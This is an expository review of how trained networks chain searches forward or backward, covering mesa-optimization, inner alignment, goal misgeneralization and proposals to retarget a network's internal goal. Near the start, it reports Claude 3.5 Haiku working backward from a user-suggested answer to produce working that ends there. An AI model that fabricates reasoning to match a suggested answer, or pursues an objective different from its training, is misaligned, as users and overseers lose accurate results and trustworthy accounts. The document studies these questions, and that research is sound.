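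To test directly for backward chaining, a researcher would look for an intermediate step that the model has represented before the line begins, such as a plan to use a comparison, and then change that step while leaving "rabbit" alone. If the model had chained backward, the opening of the line should change to suit the new step, and the line should still end in "rabbit". None of these studies included that test.

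The closest thing to backward chaining is in a different part of Lindsey and colleagues' work. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that a person had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine internally. According to the attribution graph, it divided the suggested answer, 4, by 5 to undo the upcoming multiplication, and then wrote the result, 0.8, as the value of the cosine. Weakening the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written working consistently ended at those answers.

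This is regression over one step. The goal is a final answer of 4 and the last action is to multiply by 5, so the value before it must be 0.8. The model derived this intermediate value from the endpoint, and the interventions show that it used the value. But the chain never reaches the starting point, because nothing connects 0.8 to the actual cosine. The prompt also supplied the endpoint, whereas in the couplet the model chose its own. The choice of "an" before "accountant" also goes back only one step.

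None of these studies shows a model deriving one intermediate step from an endpoint and then an earlier step from that one. Arithmetic would provide a simple test. If the problem were to multiply the cosine by 5 and then add 1, and the suggested answer were 5, a model that chained backward would have to find 4 and then 0.8. Researchers could use probes to check whether the two values appear in that order, and replacing the 4 with a 3 inside the model should change the 0.8 to 0.6.

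## Why networks chain in one direction, and how far the method carries beyond training

The search direction is also known for an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them. Bush and colleagues decoded such an agent's plans, which seemed to grow from both ends. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then found part of the mechanism in the weights of a similar agent.

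Each layer of the agent holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, one in each "channel". In some channels, a high number means the agent will push a box on that square in a particular direction, such as right. Small grids of weights extend these high numbers across the board into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Erasing the values in the 59 channels that hold paths cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing those in the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing those in a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%.

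The table sets this agent beside the networks from earlier sections.

| Network | Where the chain starts | Evidence | Longer or larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transformer | The goal, with extra climbs from other nodes | Causal tests; some weights read directly | One climb covers five edges; longer paths need the extra climbs and a rule of thumb |
| One-layer tree transformer that writes its steps | The goal | Training examples set the direction | Provably works on trees of other shapes and sizes |
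| Path-star models that write from the goal | The goal | Required output sets the direction | Test graphs had the same shape as training graphs |
| Bottleneck-latent network | The root | Internal states match a forward frontier; causal tests | Trained on 3–6 hops; the best of five versions on 7–12 |
| Transformer that merges reachable sets | Every node at once | Causal tests | Trained on up to 12 steps; handled 13 and 14 but no more |
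| Value Iteration Network | The goal | Designers built it in | Tests used new maps of the same size |
| DT-Net maze solver | The tips of side branches | Outputs match dead-end filling | Trained on 9×9 mazes; solves much larger ones without loops |
| Sokoban agent | Boxes and targets | Decoded plans, causal tests and weights | Trained on 10×10 boards; solved a 40×40 level after researchers scaled some weights |
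| Leela (chess) | Unknown | Causal tests of information flow only | Some effects at the fifth move, little sign of the seventh |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (verse) | A line's last word, with no chain found | Causal tests of the early choice | Not tested |

The tree transformer, the bottleneck-latent network and the Sokoban agent are the most useful cases for explaining direction. Researchers found a different direction in each, and nobody had built it in or written it into the training examples.

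### Fewer branches in one direction

A network might learn to search in whichever direction branches less. The tree transformer fits this explanation, since every node in its trees has at most one parent, so a backward search never branches. But a transformer can extend a whole frontier in one layer, so branching would require more storage, not more time. Brinkmann and colleagues gave their network 128 numbers per position, and its trees had only 16 nodes, so a forward frontier would probably have fitted. The more important difference may be that a forward search would also have had to record which of the root's children led to each node, while climbing from the goal to the root needs no such record.

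The bottleneck-latent network doesn't fit as well, because it expanded forward on long test problems where a backward search would never have branched. But each problem names two candidates, which removes much of the advantage of searching backward. In the generator that Cheng and Zhang describe, every long problem has 28 nodes. Two separate paths of *H* edges lead to the candidates, and 13 − *H* extra nodes hang off each path. A forward search from the root therefore reaches between 13 and 26 − *H* nodes, while a backward search from both candidates reaches 2*H*.

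| Hops (*H*) | Forward from the root | Backward from both candidates | Backward from one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13–19 nodes | 14 nodes | 7 nodes |
| 12 | 13–14 nodes | 24 nodes | 12 nodes |

The network would need to trace only one candidate back, because a candidate is ruled out if its chain doesn't reach the root. At 12 hops, though, this saves only one or two nodes compared with forward expansion. The network also learned its method on graphs from a different generator, so this case is only weak evidence against the branching explanation.

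### The order of the input

In a model that reads from left to right, the layout of the prompt limits what each position can represent. GPT-4o's planning on directed graphs, where the prompt listed each node's successors, fits this explanation best. The model did worse when planning backward, but this penalty disappeared when Ren and colleagues had it reverse every edge first and then plan forward. Random graphs should branch about equally in both directions, so branching is unlikely to explain the penalty.

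The prompt's layout can't explain why the tree transformer climbs from the goal while the bottleneck-latent network spreads out from the root. Both networks read an edge's source before its target, trained on shuffled edges, and received the question last. In the tree transformer, the layout didn't place the goal where the search starts. The last position of the prompt initially holds the root, so layer 1 has to fetch the goal before the climb can begin. This fetch requires no extra layer, because layer 1 is needed anyway to join the edges.

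### The training signal and the required output

Training examples that spell out a search can determine its direction, as they did in the proofs by Yang and colleagues and by Ma and Sojoudi. The tree transformer is the exception, because it searched from the goal to the root even though its examples ran from the root to the goal.

The direction in which a network chains may depend more on where the answer lies than on the order in which the network writes its output. The tree transformer's hardest output is the root's child on the path, and climbing from the goal reaches that node just before the root. Cheng and Zhang's networks must pick one of two candidates, and searching from the root leads to the right one. In both cases the chain starts at the end farther from the answer and runs towards it. A Value Iteration Network does this by design, spreading values from the goal to the agent's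 cell, where it chooses a move.

This idea is a conjecture drawn from a few cases, and the Sokoban agent fits it only partly. The agent outputs the next move, but it builds plans forward from the boxes as well as backward from the targets. A simple test would be to keep the tree transformer's trees and change only the question. The prompt would give an internal node and two leaves, and the network would have to pick the leaf that lies below that node. The network should now expand forward if the location of the answer determines direction, but still work upward from the leaves if branching does.

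### Fixed layers and repeated steps

A network with few sequential steps can reach farther by growing several chains at once. The Sokoban agent fits this explanation because it applies three layers three times before each move, and each round extends a path by only a few squares. Growing the path from both ends roughly halves the time before the two parts meet.

The tree transformer also has few steps available, with only five layers for lookups, but it doesn't build a long forward chain to meet its backward one. Its extra chains also run backward, from child to parent, except for a one-step lookahead. The shortage of layers may explain why it runs several chains in parallel, but it doesn't explain their direction.

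Repeating the same step doesn't favour starting from the root or from the goal either. The bottleneck-latent network's repeated step moves away from the root, a Value Iteration Network's moves away from the goal, and DT-Net's seems to start from neither.

### Forward and backward models in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have compared the two directions under controlled conditions, but they gave agents models of the environment to help them learn, rather than looking for search inside a trained network. A forward model predicts what follows a state, and a backward model predicts what came before it. The agent uses these predicted steps to improve its estimates of each state's value.

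Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, built environments whose states form levels, with each state leading only to the next level. Backward models worked better when the levels shrank from 500 states to 50 to 5, and forward models worked better when they grew from 5 to 50 to 500. In a series of two-level environments between these extremes, the advantage gradually shifted from one kind of model to the other.

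When many states lead to the same outcome, a backward model can use new information about that outcome to update them all together. If each of those states also has few successors, an update based on one successor is fairly reliable. A forward model can average over the possible successors when each state has many.

This is the opposite of the rule for search, where few predecessors favour working backward. A tree that branches away from the root therefore favours backward search but forward updates, so Chelu and colleagues' result can't explain why the tree transformer climbs.

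They also found that model errors harm planning less when the model runs backward. A wrong forward model can give a real state a value based on a successor that doesn't exist, while a wrong backward model mostly changes the value of an imaginary predecessor. In a navigation task, random transitions did less damage to backward planning than to forward planning. Backward planning also found the best policy faster when rewards were random, but even the backward models failed when rewards were extremely random.

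Backward models have a drawback of their own, because they depend on the agent's behaviour. In the long run, the probability that the agent reached state *s*′ by taking action *a* in state *s* is

*d*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / *d*(*s*′)

where *d* is how often the agent visits a state, π is its probability of choosing an action, and *P* is the forward model. Suppose states A and B both always lead to C, and nothing else does. If the agent visits A nine times as often as B, the right backward model gives A a probability of 0.9. If the agent later starts to prefer B, that figure becomes wrong, while the forward model stays correct. The Sokoban agent's backward weights may avoid this problem, since they mainly encode which pushes would fit together, and that doesn't depend on how often the agent makes them.

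Edwards, Downs and Davidson (2018), in *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on both real experience and imagined steps backward from a known goal. The agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a reward of 1 at the end and a small penalty for each step. The method beat a standard learner without imagined steps, and its advantage grew as the grid widened from 5 to 20 cells. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, it also outperformed the standard learner as the number of discs increased, but its performance fell with three discs, possibly because of overfitting.

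The method requires a known goal and a reward function that works on imagined states. The agent trains its backward model on experience near the start but uses it near the goal, so early predictions may be wrong if the two regions differ. In a maze, for example, the agent may imagine paths through walls it hasn't yet found. Edwards and colleagues argue that such paths still draw the agent towards the goal, and that the model improves as the agent finds the walls.

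Learning from the goal end has a different problem in Sokoban. Near the end of a level, the player moves boxes closer to their targets, but at the start the player may have to push them away to clear a route. In *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham and Elidan (2021) therefore used a backward agent to give their forward agent hints, rather than having the forward agent copy it. They trained the backward agent on an easier task, pulling the boxes off the targets to anywhere on the board. One hint was the forward agent's distance from the backward plan. After training on 155 levels, their solver completed 88 of 90 benchmark levels, compared with 60 without the backward agent.

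These experiments show that direction can affect how well an agent learns, and that the better direction depends on the environment. In each case the researchers supplied the direction, so the results don't show which one a network would learn by itself.

### Direction and longer problems

The networks in the table differ in search direction, recurrence and task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of direction on generalization from the effect of recurrence. The tree transformer chains backward through a fixed stack of layers, and its climb stops after five edges. The other two networks search forward or bidirectionally and repeat their steps. The bottleneck-latent network handles twice as many hops as in training, and the Sokoban agent can solve a much larger board.

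The apparent link does not hold in other cases. Yang and colleagues' network chains backward without a fixed limit, because it writes down each step and reads it back. Cheng and Zhang's chain-of-thought version writes its path forward, but it had the lowest accuracy of their five versions on long problems. The number of layers also limits the forward look-ahead that Ma and Sojoudi construct. It reaches farther than a single climb in the tree transformer only because its range doubles in the later layers, and this doubling would work equally well with the arrows reversed.

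The best evidence for recurrence comes from Cheng and Zhang's comparison of their latent and pause-token versions, which had equal room to compute. The latent versions, which fed each step's output into the next, did much better on long problems, but only they clearly matched a forward search. Recurrence may have helped by making that search possible, and a recurrent network that chained backward might have done just as well.

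The long problems also test depth more than breadth, because the longest paths leave few nodes for side branches. The forward frontier therefore stays small, but forward expansion should have the most trouble when the frontier grows. Success on these problems doesn't show that the network could search a graph with hundreds of branches.

Recurrence isn't always enough either. Taufeeque and colleagues had to multiply the weights that extend paths by 1.4 to stabilize longer paths before their agent could solve the 40×40 level. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. If each extension keeps 0.8 of the previous square's activation, about 1% is left after 20 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 raises the factor to 1.12, so the signal no longer fades, and other parts of the network keep it from growing without limit. One solved level is weak evidence that the agent's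 method generalizes, but it suggests that the strength of the weights partly limited path length, since the researchers didn't have to change the method itself.

Extra iterations don't help DT-Net with loops, which is another kind of limit. Recurrence can extend a method only if it already works on that kind of problem.

### Reversing every edge

A more direct experiment would train the same kind of network on trees and on the same trees with every edge reversed. A backward search never branches in the original trees, while a forward search never branches in the reversed ones, where the start is a leaf and the goal is the old root.

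Reversal makes the usual path-writing task too easy. The tree from the earlier example has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6. After reversal, the path from 6 to 1 is 6, 5, 3, 1, and each node before 1 has only one successor, so a network could write the path one lookup at a time without planning ahead. The researchers should instead require a single answer that depends on the whole path. They could ask for the first move from 1 towards 6 in the original tree, and for the last node before 1 on the path from 6 in the reversed tree. The answer is 3 in both cases.

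The prompt's layout also matters when the edges are reversed. Suppose the original prompt puts the source first and writes the edge 5→6 as "5 6". The reversed edge, 6→5, would also be written "5 6" if the new prompt put the target first. If the question also named the two ends in the same order as before, the two sets of training data would be identical. Networks trained on them from the same random starting weights would then be identical too, although one would count as chaining backward and the other as expanding forward. For this task, then, direction has no effect apart from the branching, the layout and the location of the answer. A test of branching against layout should use prompts that both put the source first and name the start and goal in the same order.

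To separate the effects of direction and recurrence, researchers would train two kinds of network on each of the two sets of trees. One would have six different layers, and the other would apply one layer six times. Researchers would train all four networks on paths of up to five edges and test them on longer paths using six steps. They would then retest the recurrent networks with more steps.

Cheng and Zhang's transplants could measure direction in each network. If the network climbs from the leaf, edge swaps near the leaf should take effect first. The most informative results would be these:

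| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four networks climb from the leaf | Branching or the location of the answer determines direction |
| All four begin at the node that the prompt gives as the start | Layout determines direction |
| Only the recurrent networks solve longer paths, on both sets of trees | Recurrence determines how far the method extends |
| With equal steps, both kinds of network reach farther on the same set of trees | Direction, through branching or layout, also affects how far the method extends |

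The answer lies near the old root in both versions, so the first result would need a follow-up with the question about two leaves. The experiment should also include both longer paths and trees with more branches, since Cheng and Zhang tested only longer paths.

Two published experiments come close to parts of this design. Yang and colleagues compared writing a path from the goal with writing it from the root, but they reversed the output and did not reverse the edges. Ren and colleagues reversed every edge, but in prompts to an already trained model, and they measured only its finished plans.

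## Whether the direction of chaining shows that a planner has an explicit goal

Backward chaining seems to require an explicit goal, meaning an identifiable internal representation of the end to be reached that the planning computation uses and that alters the plan if changed. A backward search starts by looking up the goal's predecessors, so it needs the goal from the first step, whereas a forward search can run for several steps without any information about the goal. If a network chains backward, researchers should therefore be able to find the goal in its activations, and changing it should redirect the whole chain. They could then identify a planner's goal before it acts, and perhaps replace it.

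This argument is limited because "goal" can mean three things, all of which a car's navigation system has. The driver enters a destination, and the program stores its coordinates in a variable that the route planner reads. The code also makes the planner look for the fastest route to whatever destination the variable contains, rather than the shortest or cheapest. In a network, the equivalents are the goal in the input, an internal pointer that the search reads, and an objective, which is whatever in the weights makes the network pursue that kind of result. Backward chaining requires a pointer, but it doesn't show what the objective is.

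In Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network, the pointer is the copy of the goal that layer 1 makes at the position where the climb begins. Suppose a tree has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, the goal is 6, and a researcher overwrites the copied goal with 2. The climb would go from 2 to 1, and the network should write 2 as its first move instead of 3, although its lookahead favours 3 whatever the goal. If the researcher overwrote the 6 with 4 instead, the first move would still be 3. At the next position, layer 1 would copy 6 from the prompt again, so the network would write 5 unless the researcher repeated the edit.

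Such edits would confirm the pointer but wouldn't show which objective the network learned. The network was trained to predict the next token of a path, and every goal in its training data was a leaf. It might have learned either "write the path to the named node" or "follow the path towards the named node until you reach a leaf". These rules differ only when the prompt names a node that has children.

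### Explicit goals without backward chaining

A forward search can have an explicit goal too, in the comparison that ends it. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) studies planners that use a learned model to predict where a sequence of actions would lead. They score a sequence *A* by

*J*(*A*) = ‖predicted final state − *E*(*g*)‖²

where *g* is an image of the goal and *E* is an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers. The planner returns the sequence with the lowest score among those it has tried. A different goal image would retarget the planner, although no chain starts from the goal. In this case, the designers supplied the comparison.

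A planner with an explicit goal may not move towards it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that in planners of this kind, the squared distance stops tracking the true distance beyond about 120 units, so moving away from the goal can improve the score. A decoder recovered the position from the encoding almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.9922, where 1 is the maximum), so the fault was in the comparison. A learned score that predicted spatial distance less well produced better plans because it accounted for walls. Someone who read only the goal from the original planner would have mispredicted where it went.

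Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck-latent network learned on its own to compare the result of its forward search with two candidates. The candidates are more like answer options than goals, but they are explicit, and the search doesn't start from them. The rhyme word that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses before it writes a line is also explicit, since researchers were able to change it, but they have found no chain running back from it.

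A goal can also guide action without being stored in any one place. In the five-cell corridor with the goal in cell 5, value iteration produced values that rise towards the goal, so an agent can reach it by following them. To send the agent to cell 1 instead, a researcher would have to rewrite the whole map of values. A Value Iteration Network also has a reward map with a peak at the goal, which is much easier to edit. But a network that had learned the values for one fixed goal would not need a separate reward peak.

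In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) deliberately represent goals in this spread-out way, describing each goal by the number of steps it takes to reach it from every other state. They prove that these distances are enough to recover an optimal policy for reaching the goal. If we include the goal's distance from itself, cell 5 of the corridor becomes (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and cell 1 becomes (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). Changing a single number would usually produce a list that matches no cell, so a researcher who edited one activation at a time could easily miss a goal that the network represents.

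Dead-end filling separates direction from goals in another way. The method depends on marks showing which two cells to leave unfilled, so a researcher could redirect it by changing either mark. But it treats the start and the goal identically, so neither serves as the destination. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, by a FAR AI researcher, calls the method "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two marked cells, but says its range of goals is too narrow to make it very useful for studying more capable systems.

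### Mesa-optimization and the Sokoban agent

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for discussing a network's own objective. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and the paper calls it the base optimizer. A trained network that is also an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. Most networks aren't mesa-optimizers. Training optimizes an image classifier for accuracy, for example, but the classifier itself doesn't generally search for anything.

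A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure the two match. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the base optimizer's safety properties may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer.

Backward chaining doesn't make a network a mesa-optimizer. In the tree network's climb, there are never alternatives to score against an objective.

The Sokoban agent is a better candidate. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Taufeeque and colleagues claim the agent shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Other researchers had already argued that some transformers are mesa-optimizers because they perform a form of regression on the examples in their prompts, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't count this as agentic behaviour.

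They base their case on parts of a search algorithm that they found in the agent's weights. The weights that extend its paths also encode how each push changes a box's position, so the agent has a partial model of its environment. When two directions compete at the same square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one, so the agent chooses between plans. It can also abandon a plan, because walls produce negative activations that travel back along a path and erase it. When the researchers made these activations positive, the neighbouring part of the plan survived in 85.1% of the tested cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent moves. Four other agents they trained from different random weights had similar channels and weights.

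They also argue that the agent's internal values differ from its training reward. The agent earned 1 for each box placed on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 at every step. The activations in its path channels act somewhat like values, because they determine which plan the agent follows, but they don't seem to include the step penalty.

To show this, the researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They set the agent's internal state so that each route was missing only its last two squares. The agent chose the longer route, although its six extra steps would reduce the reward by 0.6. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the agent chose the shorter. It normally takes short routes because they need fewer rounds to connect, and the first route completed tends to suppress the others.

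This is good evidence that the agent compares plans, but weaker evidence that it has an objective of its own. The same activation encodes both a planned push and how strongly the agent favours it, so the search has no separate score to use. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the activations differ from an ordinary value function. Their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, describe what they found as "sort of a value function", but still call the agent a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

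The missing step penalty may also reflect how the agent computes its plans rather than what it pursues. Breadth-first search finds a shortest path without penalizing length, and it would be odd to conclude that it has the wrong objective. The agent chose the longer route only after the researchers gave that route an artificial head start. Taufeeque and colleagues think the part of the network that estimates future reward probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network represents the length of its plan, even if it doesn't use it to choose between routes.

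Taufeeque and colleagues' analysis is incomplete. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, apparently to save distance. They can't yet explain how it decides to switch, which may depend on an undiscovered preference for short solutions. They also couldn't interpret 21 of the agent's 96 channels, and small changes to an obstacle sometimes altered its plan for no apparent reason. They studied only one network design on one game, and a different design might learn a different algorithm.

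Readers raised related doubts in published responses to an earlier version of the claim. In 2024, FAR AI researchers described the same agent as a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, mainly because of its behaviour. The agent often walks in circles before starting a level. When the researchers gave it extra rounds of computation at the start, 75% of the circles in its first five steps disappeared. One reader asked whether the agent was using the time to search or only to process the picture more thoroughly. The later work on the agent's weights largely answers this question in favour of search. Another reader's doubt that the agent would behave as a utility maximizer remains unresolved.

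### An agent that goes to the cheese or to the corner

Researchers have also found and edited a goal representation in an agent that nobody has shown to chain in either direction. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained this agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It sees a picture of a maze and earns a reward for reaching cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned similar rewards.

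When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Going towards the corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the cause inside the agent. About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels that track the cheese's location, each a 16×16 grid with high activations near the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same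 place.

They could also redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. With the cheese removed, the agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the edit. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities for each move on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move had these probabilities, the agent would complete a ten-move path without deviating 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all 11, though it could still arrive after a wrong or idle move.

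Moving the cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways to track the cheese. The edits were less effective for squares far from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner.

Mini and colleagues could influence the two behaviours separately. Subtracting the activations that the cheese adds made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding them a second time had no effect. They also computed a "top-right" difference by comparing each maze with a version whose reachable corner was higher up. Adding this difference made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to.

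The cheese channels represent the location of something in the input. Nothing in the picture marks the corner, so the agent's tendency to go there must come from the weights. A researcher could therefore use the cheese channels to find where the cheese is, but not to determine whether the agent will go to it. Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps between the two. This is slight evidence against a search back from the cheese, since such a search would follow the corridors.

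Backward chaining wouldn't prevent goal misgeneralization. An agent could chain back from the cheese in one maze and from the corner in another. It would have an explicit goal in each maze, but training would still have failed to determine which goal.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes using internal goals to align AI systems, a method he calls "retargeting the search". Researchers would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, find its general-purpose search process, and make the search aim at that concept. This would solve the inner alignment problem because researchers would set the objective directly, but they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth presents the idea as a baseline for research and doesn't consider it robust enough for a superintelligence.

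The proposal assumes that the system has a suitable concept and a search that can aim at it. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* questions the first assumption, arguing that the system may have only very fuzzy concepts of what people care about.

Critics in the comments on Wentworth's post focused on the search. One argued that search is slower than using heuristics, and that training would favour heuristics specific to one goal. When A* search looks for a shortest path, for example, it ranks partial paths by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining. A new goal might need a new way to estimate. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce these estimates. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which works as an estimate for any two points.

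Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Someone could change its search to maximize its number of pawns, but its heuristics for judging who will win and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. The modified engine would be much worse at the new goal than one built for it.

Wentworth also noted that a planner may generate many subgoals, and that researchers should replace only the goal of the outermost search. The critic who discussed A* saw no strong reason why this would fail in a system with that structure, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to their training tasks, with search in a minor role.

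Small trained planners give some support to both sides. The tree network's lookups work for any named goal, but its lookahead ignores the goal. The Sokoban agent can extend a path from a target anywhere on the board, but all its known machinery is for moving boxes and the player. The chess network Leela has attention heads that matter mainly in particular kinds of winning line, and these heads would probably be little use for collecting pawns. The cheese agent can be partly redirected even though it isn't known to search, so successful retargeting isn't evidence of search.

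An edit can even redirect an agent without changing its goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that move towards states whose internal representations resemble the goal's, even when there is a shorter path to the goal. The researchers gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal. The agent often made a detour into the patch, even on runs where it later reached the true goal. Someone who saw only the detour might have concluded that the researchers had changed the agent's goal, when they had changed how it represented the patch.

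*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, as linguists and logicians do for sentences. In the cheese agent, the form is a peak in a grid. The peak might mean "cheese" or just "something the colour of the cheese", and moving the peak can't show which. Testing this would require mazes that contain other objects of the same colour.

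### A retargeting test

The Sokoban agent is a good subject for a stricter test because researchers already know where it stores its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues changed its action in 86.3% of cases by editing the channels for box movements. This shows that the agent uses its plan, but it doesn't show which representation sets the plan's endpoint. They also found eight channels that mostly mark targets, with some marking boxes or the agent.

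Suppose a level has one box and one target, T, with an empty square, U, on the far side of a wall. Researchers would move the agent's internal target signal from T to U without changing the picture. If this signal is an explicit goal, a backward chain should grow from U and meet the chain from the box, and the agent should push the box around the wall to U.

The edit would have to cover every route by which the target's location reaches the plan. The network's first layers start path segments beside the target directly from the picture, and their output re-enters the computation in every round. Changing only the eight channels might therefore fail even if the agent has an explicit goal. As one control, the researchers should substitute the target signal from another level whose target is also at T, which should change nothing. As another, they should make an equally large edit to unrelated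 channels, which shouldn't send the box to U.

| Result of moving the signal to U | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The whole plan changes, and the box goes around the wall to U | The search reads an explicit goal |
| The agent pushes the box towards U but gets stuck at the wall | The signal attracts the agent but doesn't guide its planning |
| Only the next move changes | The edit affects how the agent acts, not the goal of its plan |
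| Nothing changes | The edit missed the goal, or other copies of it remain |

The first result would settle whether the agent has an internal pointer to its target, but not whether its objective differs from the training reward. Testing that requires levels where the objective and the reward would favour different plans. The weights that extend the agent's paths in a straight line are larger than those that make them turn, so the agent might choose a long straight route over a shorter one with many turns. If it regularly did so on ordinary levels, with no edits to its internal state, the missing step penalty would be a difference in its objective. If it took the shorter route, the penalty would be missing only from how it computes its plans.
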